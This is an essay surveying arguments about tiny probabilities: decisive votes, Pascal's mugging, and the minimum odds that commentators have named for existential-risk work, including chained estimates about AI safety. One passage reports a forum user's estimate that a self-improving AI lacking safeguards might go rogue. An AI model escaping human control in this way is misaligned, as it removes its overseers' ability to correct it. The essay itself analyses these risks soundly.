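Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), derives a lower limit that needs almost no data. Suppose that two candidates compete for n votes under simple majority rule, and that the underdog has a probability u of winning. Draw a curve showing how likely each possible share of the vote is, and assume that it has only one peak. The peak can't be on both sides of the 50% mark, so on at least one side the curve never falls as it approaches the middle. That side covers about n/2 possible results, and their total probability is at least u. A tie is at least as likely as any of the others, so its probability is at least the average, which gives

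chance of a decisive vote ≥ 2u / n.

In an election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is at least 1 in 10 million if the candidates are evenly matched, 1 in 50 million if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1 in 500 million if the underdog has a 1% chance.

Some published estimates are far lower. The philosopher Jason Brennan estimated roughly 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ for an election the size of the 2004 presidential race. In his model, each of about 122 million voters independently has a 50.5% chance of supporting the leading candidate. With that many voters, the leader's final share will almost certainly be extremely close to 50.5%, so the model practically rules out a tie. Ord objects that nobody knows the leader's expected share so precisely before an election. If it might be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a decisive vote returns to roughly 1 in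 n. He also points out that the kind of event Brennan's model practically rules out has happened. In the Australian state of Victoria in 1985, with about 2.5 million people voting, one more vote in a single district would have decided which party controlled the upper house.

Gelman (2024) argues in *A new argument for estimating the probability* that such precision matters even when every estimate is tiny, because chances of one in a million and one in a billion lead to very different decisions once a voter multiplies them by a large enough benefit. He disagrees with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought that the precision didn't matter because the chance was below 1 in 10,000 anyway.

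*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) does this multiplication for a voter who cares equally about everyone. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit to each citizen if the better candidate wins, and d the chance of a decisive vote. The vote is worth ½ × b × N × d to the public. The ½ appears because a decisive vote only makes or breaks a tie, and Barnett assumes each candidate has an even chance of winning a tie. If d is 1/N, the number of citizens cancels out and the vote is worth b/2. American federal taxes come to about $10,000 per citizen per year. If one candidate would spend the money 5% more efficiently, b is $500 and a vote is worth $250, which is far more than it costs most people to vote.

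Because N cancels, a vote can be worth the same $250 in a country of one million people or 300 million. But a voter who ignores any chance below one in a million would vote in the smaller country and stay home in the larger one. The size of the electorate doesn't seem to justify that difference, which is a strong reason to doubt that a minimum chance should apply to one person's share.

The fact that millions of people vote is weaker evidence, because most of them probably have other reasons. A commenter on Gelman's post votes in a state where the result is certain, to add to the size of the victory. Others think democracy works only if most people take part. The calculation favours voting only when the contest is fairly close. Gelman puts the chance of a tied presidential vote in California at much less than 1 in 20 million.

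Estimates about elections also rest on better evidence than estimates about existential risk. Statisticians can check their election models against thousands of past results, while nobody has a record of catastrophes that one donation prevented. A commenter on Lewis's post about small probabilities proposed that a chance, however tiny, isn't Pascalian if it rests on solid evidence. By that standard, voting clearly isn't Pascalian, but a $100 donation with the same estimated chance of success might be, because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

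Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, thinks it is hard to find a view of small chances that undermines the usual arguments for protecting the long-term future without also undermining the arguments for voting, wearing seat belts and building safer nuclear reactors. But he doesn't think every chance is worth pursuing, and calls it naive to put preventing extinction first even at odds of one in a quadrillion. The comparison with voting supports the same limit, because it shows that a small share of a promising effort can be worth having, but voting never means joining an effort that will almost certainly fail.

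### When a small share differs from a long shot

Lewis notes that a single signature on a petition is also very unlikely to decide the outcome. Suppose that a town council will act if 10,000 people sign, and that the final count is equally likely to be any number from 5,000 to 15,000. The petition has about an even chance of success, and each signature has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of tipping it. Now suppose that a resident can instead send the mayor a message, which takes no longer than signing. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the mayor reads the messages she gets and does what they ask. Otherwise, she ignores them all.

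The resident has the same chance of making the difference either way, so the two actions have the same expected value. But a few thousand extra signatures could make the petition almost certain to succeed, while a few thousand extra messages would achieve nothing, because if the mayor ignores one message she ignores them all.

Long shots can add up as well, if they don't all fail for the same reason. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. Someone who ignores small chances would launch none of them, even if launching them all would almost certainly stop the asteroid. Similarly, if ten million projects cost $100 each, and each has an independent 1-in-100-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%, almost as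 good as the $1 billion effort's 10%. But if all ten million rely on the same far-fetched assumption, such as a stranger having magic powers, funding them all may leave the total chance at 1 in 100 million.

Kosonen argues that people should consider whether everyone's efforts together have a large enough chance to matter. On the cautious assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill used for AI, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, but $1 billion lowers it by 1 in 100,000, which she thinks is too much to ignore. That is still far below the 10% in the earlier example, and someone who required the joint effort to have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would refuse to take part.

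A commenter on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an outline of Kosonen's paper, doubts that the joint figure should matter to one donor, who controls $10,000 and can't decide what happens to the rest of the $1 billion. One possible answer is that people should follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it. The commenter finds this unconvincing because nobody gets to choose the rules that everyone else follows. Another answer comes from evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. A decision to donate then counts partly as evidence that other people who think in similar ways will donate too. The commenter finds this answer more plausible, but only if a donor's choice is linked to those of similar agents across a vast, perhaps infinite, multiverse.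 The commenter thinks it fairly likely that such a multiverse exists, so this answer may succeed.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't justify a minimum for one person's share, because the same problem arises when one person makes all the choices. Lewis estimates very roughly that failing to look before crossing a road adds about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. A person who ignores risks that small would never look, and over 60 years of crossing once a day they would have about a one-in-six chance of being seriously hurt.

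A high chance of joint success doesn't show that one person's contribution is worthwhile either. If an effort has a 90% chance of success but already has all the money it can use, another $100 won't raise that chance. People can also make the joint chance look better by defining the group more broadly. "Everyone who is trying to prevent extinction" may well have a good chance of succeeding, but that doesn't justify one member's work on a plan that can't succeed.

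The difference between a small share and a long shot should therefore matter to the person deciding, but mainly because it helps them estimate their own share. If their share is small because many people are contributing to something likely to work, they can reasonably compare its expected value with what their money or career would achieve elsewhere. But if the whole plan probably can't work, the estimate depends almost entirely on how much confidence the plan deserves, and recruiting more people won't improve that estimate.

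## The minimum odds people have stated, from one in ten to one in a million

Someone who goes strictly by expected value needs no minimum odds, because an effort is worth making whenever its odds are better than break-even. Other people want a minimum chance of success before they commit, however high the stakes. Few have named a figure, and most of those who have did so in passing, in blog posts and the comments below them. Their figures run from about one in ten to one in a million. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because some figures refer to the size of a danger and others to the chance of averting it.

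### Around one in ten

The most demanding condition came from a sceptic about Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The sceptic would "possibly" reconsider if a convincing argument showed, with high confidence in both numbers, that AI had at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and that the institute could cut this to 1%. To meet this condition, the institute's joint efforts alone would have to lower the risk by at least nine percentage points.

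Another participant replied with a comparison to asteroid tracking, where about $100 million of searching had removed at most a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At the same price per unit of risk, removing nine percentage points would be worth $9 trillion. Governments and big foundations would be funding the work long before anyone could prove so large an effect. A donor who waits for that proof, like someone who will give to malaria relief only if each dollar prevents 1,000 cases, will always find that people with lower standards have funded the work first.

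This is a good argument against treating nine points as a general minimum, but the sceptic didn't quite do that. They were trying to say what would make them take the institute's research much more seriously, and they doubted that the research had much effect on humanity's chances at all.

In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed as "Nuts!" his colleague Leo Szilard's idea that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction, which could power a bomb. When Szilard and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

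Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, takes this conversation from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He thinks Fermi's estimate of 10% was too low. Known physics gave no particular reason to expect that chain reactions were impossible, so Fermi should have expected them to work. Yudkowsky also suspects that Fermi might have said 1% if he had seen Rabi's reply coming, and one in 10,000 if 1% didn't end the conversation, though he admits that this may be unkind to a famously good estimator. Setting minimum odds doesn't prevent this, because anyone who dislikes a conclusion can pick an estimate below the minimum.

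Commenters on the post defended Fermi. Nobody had yet measured whether splitting a uranium atom releases enough spare neutrons to keep a reaction going, and natural uranium doesn't explode by itself. On that evidence, 10% may have been a fair guess. If it was, Rabi's reply deserves more credit than Yudkowsky gives it, because it shows that a danger can be worth taking seriously even when an honest expert expects it not to happen. But Rabi was talking about the danger, not about anyone's chance of averting it, and Fermi could take the idea seriously without giving up anything else.

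Yudkowsky has spoken favourably of acting on a 7% chance of success, the figure from the recorded AI safety talk mentioned earlier. He didn't necessarily agree with the figure, but he said that a 7% chance of a large payoff is a reasonable cause for action in sane people and is why someone would start an internet company. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a founder whose company fails can usually start another and investors spread their money over many companies, while someone who spends a career on a single catastrophe has neither advantage.

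In the comments on his own post, Yudkowsky sounds more reluctant. He wrote that a 10% danger is much too large to leave out of a major strategic decision, but that he would be uncomfortable building his life around one. He imagined that an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity might be on its way and might be stoppable, but that nobody was doing anything about it. If the probability of disaster were 10%, he would keep working on AI and be "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side".

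The two remarks are compatible, because 7% was a chance of success and 10% was the probability of a danger, which anyone would have a smaller chance of averting. Yudkowsky also thought he already had something better to work on. In another discussion, he told colleagues to reject outright any claim that the existential risk from AI was below 5%, rather than answer that even a small probability is worth addressing. He thought listeners would take that answer as an attempt to shut down debate about the number, or as a sign of a weak case.

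Some funders accept a 10% chance of success as a matter of policy. In *Hits-based giving*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He considered a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths, and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, as promising as a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500. In a talk that Open Philanthropy (2017) transcribed, Karnofsky described a donor who makes ten big bets, nine of which fail, some comically, while the tenth does well enough to make up for the rest.

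Karnofsky used historical examples to argue that such successes happen. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, which may have saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that these cases might suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember the gambles that worked, but said he hadn't picked them from a very large number of attempts.

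Hits-based giving has no minimum odds. The 90% is the failure rate the funder will tolerate, and a large enough payoff could justify a much smaller chance of success. The funder kept this approach when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In its newer account of the policy, it predicts that some grants will achieve nothing, many will do about as well as expected, and a few will produce a disproportionate share of the good.

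A funder can accept a 10% chance of success more easily than most people can because it makes many grants. If ten grants each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. A person with one career gets only one such chance. If all ten grants were meant to prevent the same catastrophe and all ten fail, no later success can make up for it.

### From one in a hundred to one in a thousand

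Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many conclude that they should work on existential risk. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, argues that the case for this work doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and cares more about people alive now than about distant generations. He thinks such a career is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or if a biological disaster has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%, well above the minimum he thinks the argument needs.

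These are baseline risks, so Thornley's objection to arguing from a high chance of catastrophe applies. Nanda had said that a 1% chance of extinction, from a problem that fewer than 500 people were working on, felt "totally sufficient" to him. A critic made much the same point as Thornley in the comments, replying that a person also needs a good plan for reducing that chance. The small number of workers supports Nanda's case, because an early recruit to a neglected field may find important work that nobody has done. But a field can also be small because nobody knows what to do, and then joining it achieves very little.

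A commenter in a 2022 discussion of whether anyone could still make AI safe wanted altruistic decisions to give less weight to outcomes so unlikely that one would expect to see anything as extreme less than once in human history. For a problem as large as AI safety, they put this threshold at around a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. They dropped their objection to working on the problem if humanity's chance of success was still over 1%.

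The commenter gave three reasons. People have little experience of very unlikely events and overestimate the ones that somebody brings to their attention. They also judge enormous benefits badly. And even if both estimates were right, the commenter thought it dubious to throw away most of the value in the likely cases for the sake of an unlikely one. Only this last reason supports a minimum. People who overestimate small chances and large benefits should correct their estimates, and a corrected estimate might still favour a long shot. The "once in human history" test is also vague. It apparently gives 1 in 1,000 only if humanity faces about a thousand gambles on this scale, and nobody has a good way to count them.

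The same commenter calculated that, for someone who cares only about preventing deaths, spending $10 billion to cut the chance of ten billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 would be worse than buying bed nets. This is consistent with the break-even formula, by which a $10 billion effort needs a 1 in 5,000 chance of success at $5,000 a life. For a person with those values, the 1 in 1,000 minimum rules out very few efforts that their cost wouldn't already rule out. The minimum matters far more to someone who counts future generations, because their break-even chance may be millions of times smaller.

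### Yudkowsky's refusal of one in two thousand

In the 2013 argument about donations to Yudkowsky's institute, a critic accused its supporters of multiplying a 1-in-2,000 chance by seven billion lives. Before checking the talk in question, Yudkowsky promised to disown its argument if it gave safe AI no better than a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving the world. He said he did not "positively engage in long-term projects" at such odds. As before, he meant the whole project's chance of success, not one donor's share.

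In the comments on *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he added that he was usually fine with dropping a one-time probability of 0.1% from his calculations. "One-time" matters because a 0.1% risk run every week adds up to about 5% over a year. He began the post itself with a lower figure, writing that people who stake their lives on one chance in 10,000 of an enormous reward are "almost certainly doomed in practice".

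A reader joked that such a person is doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. The criticism is fair, because a 1 in 10,000 chance means almost certain failure, and that doesn't settle whether the rare success would be worth it. Yudkowsky's stronger claim is that this kind of reasoning never leads to success in real life unless the person has underestimated the chance. That may be true, but the only case he examines closely is Fermi's, where he thinks someone did underestimate it. He has no record of how people who pursued such chances fared.

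His better practical reason is that a person's attention is limited. Someone looking for possible catastrophes will find dozens with a probability of about 0.01% each. If they panic over every one, they will have no time left to find a danger whose probability looks large at face value.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that a better project should be available. He expected powerful new technologies in several fields, including biotechnology, brain-computer interfaces and AI. In such a world, he argued, anyone who finds a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate should be able to find a larger chance of affecting it just as much. If no existing project has better odds than 1 in 2,000, he thought somebody should start one that does. He said people who know they can't start one themselves should fund anyone launching a new project whose odds aren't known to be that low.

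This is sensible advice about where to look, but it doesn't establish a minimum. If two projects would save the same future and cost the same, a person who maximises expected value also picks the likelier one. The advice doesn't cover cases where the search fails and 1 in 2,000 is the best chance anyone has.

Yudkowsky's minimum can also mislead people whose contributions would differ between projects. Suppose someone could either start a project alone with a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, or join 10,000 equal contributors to a project with a 10% chance, where their own share would be 1 in 100,000. The minimum rules out the lone project, though they would do fifty times as much good there. Yudkowsky also advises comparing the effect of the next unit of effort, but that comparison doesn't help if the minimum has already ruled out the better option.

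Yudkowsky's own test for rules of this kind raises the same difficulty. He asks whether a rule would ruin the planet if reality actually handed people a high-stakes situation, and he discards it if the answer is yes. A rule against projects with a 1 in 2,000 chance fails the test in a world where every project's chance is that low. He didn't expect to live in such a world, and in 2013 this let him keep the rule. (He later became much more pessimistic about the chance of success.)

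He also warns against being what he calls half a rationalist, someone who corrects one of two mistakes but keeps the other. The first mistake is using clever arguments to shrink the probability of anything important, for instance by comparing Szilard with cranks who think the fate of the world depends on them. The second is multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs. Someone who makes both mistakes may at least act when action is needed, but someone who stops multiplying and keeps shrinking the probabilities will ignore every danger, including the real ones. So Yudkowsky thinks anyone who sets minimum odds must also stop making excuses for low estimates.

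### Avoiding a danger and pursuing a goal

Yudkowsky refused projects with a 1-in-2,000 chance of success, but added that he sometimes avoids doing things because of dangers that small. Many people would agree. Someone might cancel an optional expedition over a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying, and also refuse to spend ten years on an invention with a 1-in-2,000 chance of making them rich.

The amount people would have to give up explains much of this difference. Cancelling the expedition means giving up a holiday, while the invention takes a decade. If avoiding the danger also took ten years, far fewer people would bother. Preventing a loss and producing an equally valuable gain are worth the same at the same odds, so expected value gives no separate reason to treat them differently. Work on existential risk is both an attempt to avoid a danger and, for the people who do it, a long project that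 will probably fail.

The difference helps to explain why 1 in 10,000 appears on both sides of the debate. Yudkowsky uses it as the odds of a payoff that nobody should plan their life around. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* applies it to dangers, and says that anyone who dismisses a risk above about that level as a Pascal's mugging should seriously reconsider. The post points out that if people could ignore every risk below 50%, Russian roulette would be fine as long as the gun had enough chambers. It also accuses people of selectively calling an argument Pascalian when it would require them to change their lives, while nobody says this about the worry that the war in Ukraine might turn nuclear.

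Its author also rejects the view that people should ignore chances below 1 in 10,000. The argument is that even someone who does ignore small chances has no excuse for ignoring one above that figure. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives a different reason for a similar cutoff. People can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100, and even 1 in 10,000 if they have learned to think with numbers, but at 1 in a billion they mostly confuse themselves. This limit on human judgement would not apply to a one-in-a-billion chance calculated from good data, such as the chance of winning two lotteries in a row.

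### One in a million

Lewis accepts much longer odds. He suggests one in a million as a very conservative threshold, and argues that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging at or above it. He is less definite about lower odds, though one in ten billion seems "reasonably pascalian" to him. He was answering people who say that working on a risk they put at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He replies that if a risk is a tenth as likely, work on it is a tenth as promising, other things being equal, but it doesn't become absurd.

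His evidence is that people already act on such chances and regard this as ordinary prudence. His examples include the pilots who rehearse engine failures, and building safety. About one structure in a million, or fewer, collapses each year. Collapses are this rare because designers, builders and inspectors each remove some of the risk, and because a good design can survive the failure of any one part. One careless inspection would probably do no harm, but people still admire thorough inspectors and don't regard them as victims of Pascal's mugging.

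Some of these precautions take more work than a pre-flight briefing, and accident investigators and safety engineers spend whole careers on dangers this remote. Their careers are worthwhile because, as with airline flights, the same small risk recurs so often. In a country with ten million buildings, a one-in-a-million annual chance of collapse for each building means about ten collapses a year. If better inspection halves the rate, it prevents five a year, or 200 over a forty-year career. The inspectors can be almost certain that their joint work saves lives, so their example is weak evidence about whether anyone should devote a career to a one-in-a-million chance of a single success.

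Asteroid defence is a better test. By Lewis's figures the danger is at most one in a million per century, but people have worked on it for decades, steadily improving their searches and recently testing a way to prevent a collision. So some people do spend their careers trying to prevent a catastrophe that will almost certainly not happen in their lifetimes.

But asteroid tracking has been a small effort. If $100 million of tracking removed a one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion people, it saved 8,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is excellent value for a government, but two and a half times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The one-in-a-million figure was also a generous upper limit, so the true cost per life was probably higher. Public approval of asteroid tracking shows that people will pay a modest amount to remove a very small chance of disaster, but it is much weaker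 evidence that thousands of people should devote their lives to doing so.

Lewis allows that people may insure themselves too heavily, and that perhaps the asteroid researchers should work on something else. If so, he argues, the reason is that the costs exceed the benefits, which people can see without a special rule against small chances. He also accepts that dividing up a risk can make any precaution look negligible, so he would count a risk as large enough if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

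He would keep working on the same risks even if they turned out to be as unlikely as an asteroid impact. The baseline risk would then be one in a million, so he would be accepting a far smaller chance of averting the catastrophe himself. He suspects that this work would still be the best use of a career, though he thinks that depends on how much the future is worth.

One commenter on a different discussion accepted even longer odds for a single grant. They thought it reasonable that $7,000 for a promising line of research might have a one-in-ten-million chance of averting human extinction, about the same as the chance of swinging an American presidential election. They judged how low the chance could go by what humanity could afford. If the world spends $70 billion on existential risk over twenty years, it could fund ten million such grants, and a one-in-ten-million chance from each seemed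 to them a good return. They said this could hold even at one in a billion.

This is one of the few figures with a calculation behind it, and the calculation is mostly right. If the grants succeed or fail independently, ten million of them have about a 63% chance of averting extinction at one in ten million each, and about a 1% chance at one in a billion each. An effort costing $70 billion breaks even at about 1 in 570 if only people alive today count, so even the 1% chance would be enough. But the commenter's minimum is really a minimum for the joint effort, divided by the number of grants.

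### Principles, rules of thumb and temperament

People who quote these figures often treat them as competing answers to one question. The table shows how little they have in common.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it applies to | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percentage points | A sceptic about Yudkowsky's institute | Chance of joint success | What might change one person's mind |
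| 10% | Rabi | Baseline risk | A judgement about one danger |
| 10% | Karnofsky | Success of one grant | An illustration of expected value |
| 1% or 0.1% | Nanda | Baseline risk | A level he considers sufficient |
| 1 in 1,000 | A commenter in 2022 | Chance of joint success | A rule of thumb, partly based on a principle |
| 1 in 2,000 | Yudkowsky | Chance of joint success | A rule of thumb and a report of his own practice |
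| 1 in a million | Lewis | Mostly baseline risk | A level he considers sufficient |

Several of these figures are not minimums. Nanda and Lewis each name odds they consider high enough, without settling whether lower odds would also be enough. Yudkowsky's discomfort at building his life around a 10% danger reflects his temperament, and he doesn't argue that other people should share it. The commenter who wanted to give less weight to very unlikely outcomes comes closest to stating a principle, but that principle alone doesn't explain why the minimum should be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

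Most of the figures are also hard to use because the people who gave them didn't specify how much money or work they had in mind. A reader of Yudkowsky's post did give a price when explaining why they signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a dead person's brain in the hope that future technology can revive them. They had estimated at least a 5% chance that it would work, and they signed up because it cost $20 a month. At ten times the price, they said, they would have waited until they were much richer, even though their estimate would have been the same. Someone who says that one in ten is enough, or that one in a thousand isn't, should likewise specify whether they mean for a $100 donation or for forty years of work.

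Temperament still matters when someone is deciding whether to devote a career to this work. Nanda thinks it reasonable to accept the arguments intellectually but not feel able to spend one's life reducing unlikely risks. He says he gets much of his own motivation from intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who value the work. Yudkowsky doubts that Szilard would have persisted if he had really believed that chain reactions had only a tiny chance of mattering. He thinks a person with that belief would invent better refrigerators instead. Someone who can't stay motivated at 1% odds will probably do poor work, which makes them even less likely to make a difference. Donors don't have this problem, because a donation is worth the same whether or not the donor expects it to succeed.

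## How the chance of success is estimated

A minimum chance of success is useful only to someone who can estimate that chance. For asteroids, astronomers can calculate orbits and use the Moon's craters to estimate how often large rocks have hit it. Nobody has similar records for engineered pandemics or advanced AI. Even for asteroids, the records help people estimate only the danger, so they still have to use judgement to decide whether a particular project will help.

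The usual method is to break the question into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. The speaker in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* recommends writing down every step that must hold for the work to succeed, including those a person believes only because the people who believe them seem smart. The speaker's first argument for working on AI safety left out a step about timing. If advanced AI were certainly more than a century away, and some other catastrophe might happen within 20 years, people should work on the other catastrophe instead.

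### A chain of four guesses

The 7% chance that Yudkowsky reviewed in 2013 came from a chain of this kind. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the estimate and presented it at a conference in New York in October 2009. The conference programme, reproduced by Ross (2009) in *Singularity Summit 2009*, lists her talk as "a back of the envelope calculation".

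| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI eventually arrives | 80% | 80% |
| It kills everyone if nobody creates safeguards | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to create the safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work is the reason they manage it | 30% | 7.7% |

The percentages in the middle column are conditional probabilities, so each one assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Salamon gave the final product as 7%.

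The same guesses imply that the chance of catastrophe is about 38%, because humanity needs safeguards in 64% of cases and fails to create them in 60% of those. Without current work, people would create the safeguards in only 28% of the cases where they need them, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 46%. The difference is the 7.7 percentage points that current work contributes. After a quick conference talk on these figures, a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) guessed wrongly that the 7% was the chance of the world ending.

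Salamon then converted the probability into lives saved. A reader who commented on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) quoted her as saying that $100 of funding, or half a day of work, saves something like 800 lives. Seven per cent of 7 billion people is 490 million, so her figures would fit an effort that cost about $60 million and took about 1,200 years of full-time work in total. Her funding figure works out to 12.5 cents per life, which is 40,000 times cheaper than saving a life with bed nets for $5,000. Another reader replied that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that is probably wrong. Salamon herself had told the audience not to trust it too much.

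If the result is wrong, the mistake is unlikely to be in the first two steps. Yudkowsky found both 80% figures suspicious, because people who want an argument to sound reasonable often drift towards moderate numbers. He thought advanced AI was more than 80% likely to arrive eventually, and that a 20% chance of surviving it without safeguards was too high. But raising both figures to 95% only increases the product from 7.7% to about 11%. The last step could be wrong by far more. If the chance that current work makes the difference is 0.3% instead of 30%, the product falls to about 1 in 1,300. If that chance is below about 1 in 500, the product falls below 1 in 2,000 and the effort fails Yudkowsky's own test.

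### What would have happened anyway

Yudkowsky thought that 30% was, if anything, too low. He expected that even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else solved the problem, MIRI would have had something to do with their success, because hardly anyone could work on the subject before MIRI existed. But as his critic pointed out, a donor needs to know the chance that humanity would survive with MIRI's funding and die without it.

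A researcher can inspire a discovery that someone else would have made a year later, and then the researcher belongs in the history of the discovery but didn't change whether it happened. (A year's delay could still be fatal if the catastrophe came first, so the timing matters too.)

*Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) has trouble with the same question in listing MIRI's achievements. One candidate is the ethics board that Google had agreed to set up for its AI research. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, MIRI's largest and third-largest donors, were expected to press Google to follow the board's advice. But the piece concedes that Thiel, Tallinn and the AI researcher Shane Legg might have pushed for the same board even if they had never heard of MIRI. It compares this to not knowing whether fewer Americans would vote Democrat if there were no Democratic National Committee.

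This question was about a past event and still had no clear answer, so a forecast of which organisation will make the difference decades from now is unlikely to be more reliable.

### The billion-to-one estimate

Three years before the argument about Salamon's talk, a critic writing as multifoliaterose on the discussion site LessWrong had given a much lower estimate. The critic put Yudkowsky's probability of "playing a critical role on the Friendly AI project that you're working on" at less than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that would reliably act for humanity's good.

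Yudkowsky objected to the one-in-a-billion figure, and other users tried to work out where it had come from. One pointed out that the claim was ambiguous, because Yudkowsky was already the project's main researcher and so in one sense was certain to play a critical role. This user suggested splitting the figure into the chances that anyone ever creates Friendly AI, that the Singularity Institute contributes if someone does, and that Yudkowsky contributes if the institute does. If the three were equal, each would have to be one in a thousand to give one in a billion.

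Another user thought the estimate was plainly too low, just as anyone can tell without a set of scales that a man doesn't weigh 100 tonnes. The user argued for this with a calculation in two parts. The first is the chance that someone creates human-level AI in the not-too-distant future. The user put this at 80% but would accept anything down to 1% as a reasonable opinion. The second is Yudkowsky's chance of getting a critical role if that happens. Suppose that there are ten such roles, and that they go at random to ten of the N people who are about as well qualified as he is. Then

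chance of a critical role = 0.01 × 10 / N.

For this to equal one in a billion, N has to be 100 million people. But only 3.3 million people worked in all computing and mathematical occupations. The user guessed that one in a hundred of them had heard of Friendly AI, and that none had devoted their lives to it.

The user stopped after showing that one in a billion was much too low, but the same figures also give an estimate. One percent of 3.3 million people is 33,000, and with N at 33,000 the formula gives a chance of about 3 in a million. This is 3,000 times the critic's number but still far below one in ten. Even with the user's own 80% for the technology, the chance is only about 1 in 4,000. At 80%, the chance would reach one in ten only if the field had no more than 80 qualified people.

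If the only real candidates were people prepared to spend their lives on the problem, there may have been fewer than 80 in 2010. The estimate changes by a factor of several hundred depending on who counts as a candidate, which the calculation can't determine.

The critic replied that some researchers in pure mathematics are many orders of magnitude more productive than others, and that the same is probably true of work on Friendly AI. The critic also suspected that the institute's staff were not near the top, because talented people are rare and few of them had yet thought about the subject. This is a good objection to assigning the roles at random. If the roles go to the ten ablest people, an average candidate has almost no chance of getting one and an exceptional candidate is nearly certain to, so the answer depends mostly on how good a researcher Yudkowsky was.

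The other reply was that the calculation assumes Friendly AI will arrive before dangerous AI. The user's first step covers only the arrival of human-level AI. Someone could play a critical role in a safe design that comes too late, or fill a role that someone else would have filled just as well. So even if all the inputs are right, 3 in a million is too high an estimate of the chance that Yudkowsky's work averts a catastrophe.

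A third user disputed the claim that nobody could reasonably give AI less than a 1% chance of being developed. The user argued that the chances of AI first appearing in each 50-year period of the Earth's history can't add up to more than 100%, so almost all of those periods must have a tiny chance. That is true, but a period in which thousands of people are trying to build AI is unlike most of the others.

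### Missing routes and misplaced certainty

Multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of steps nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps that are each 80% likely have a combined chance of only 11%. That is the right estimate if success requires all ten steps and there is no other way to succeed. But if there are three separate routes to success, each with an 11% chance, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 29%. An estimate can also be too low if it ignores how success at earlier steps changes the chance of success at later ones. A team that has solved nine hard problems is probably very good, so its chance of solving the tenth should be higher than an untested team's.

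In 2010, a LessWrong user corrected their own mistake of this kind. They had dismissed the danger of an AI suddenly improving itself beyond anyone's control because they thought the first AI able to improve itself would probably do so slowly. On reflection, they gave that first AI a 10% chance of improving suddenly, but thought there was a 30% chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen would. With a 10% chance that such an AI lacked adequate safeguards and a 10% chance that it then went rogue, the risk of disaster was 0.3%, which the user called "completely unacceptable". Counting only the first AI would have given 0.1%.

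In 2015, the writer Scott Alexander made a broader case against assigning tiny probabilities. A research group had published an online calculator for AI risk whose lowest probability option was 0.01%. People complained that they wanted to enter one in a million, or one in a billion. One of them put the chance of human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less".

Alexander thought that almost nobody is entitled to such confidence. In experiments with true-or-false trivia questions, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time. People who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times too often. To deserve that level of confidence about AI, a person would have to be able to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with similar predictions about the next century of technology and make at most one mistake.

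He also listed routes to AI that his readers had probably not considered. If there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than anyone alive, and a 1% chance that those people can then build AI within the century, this route alone gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of AI this century. If there is a 10% chance that a human-level mind is mostly a scaled-up rat brain, and a 10% chance that researchers can match a rat this century, that route gives 1 in 100. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has in effect ruled out both routes.

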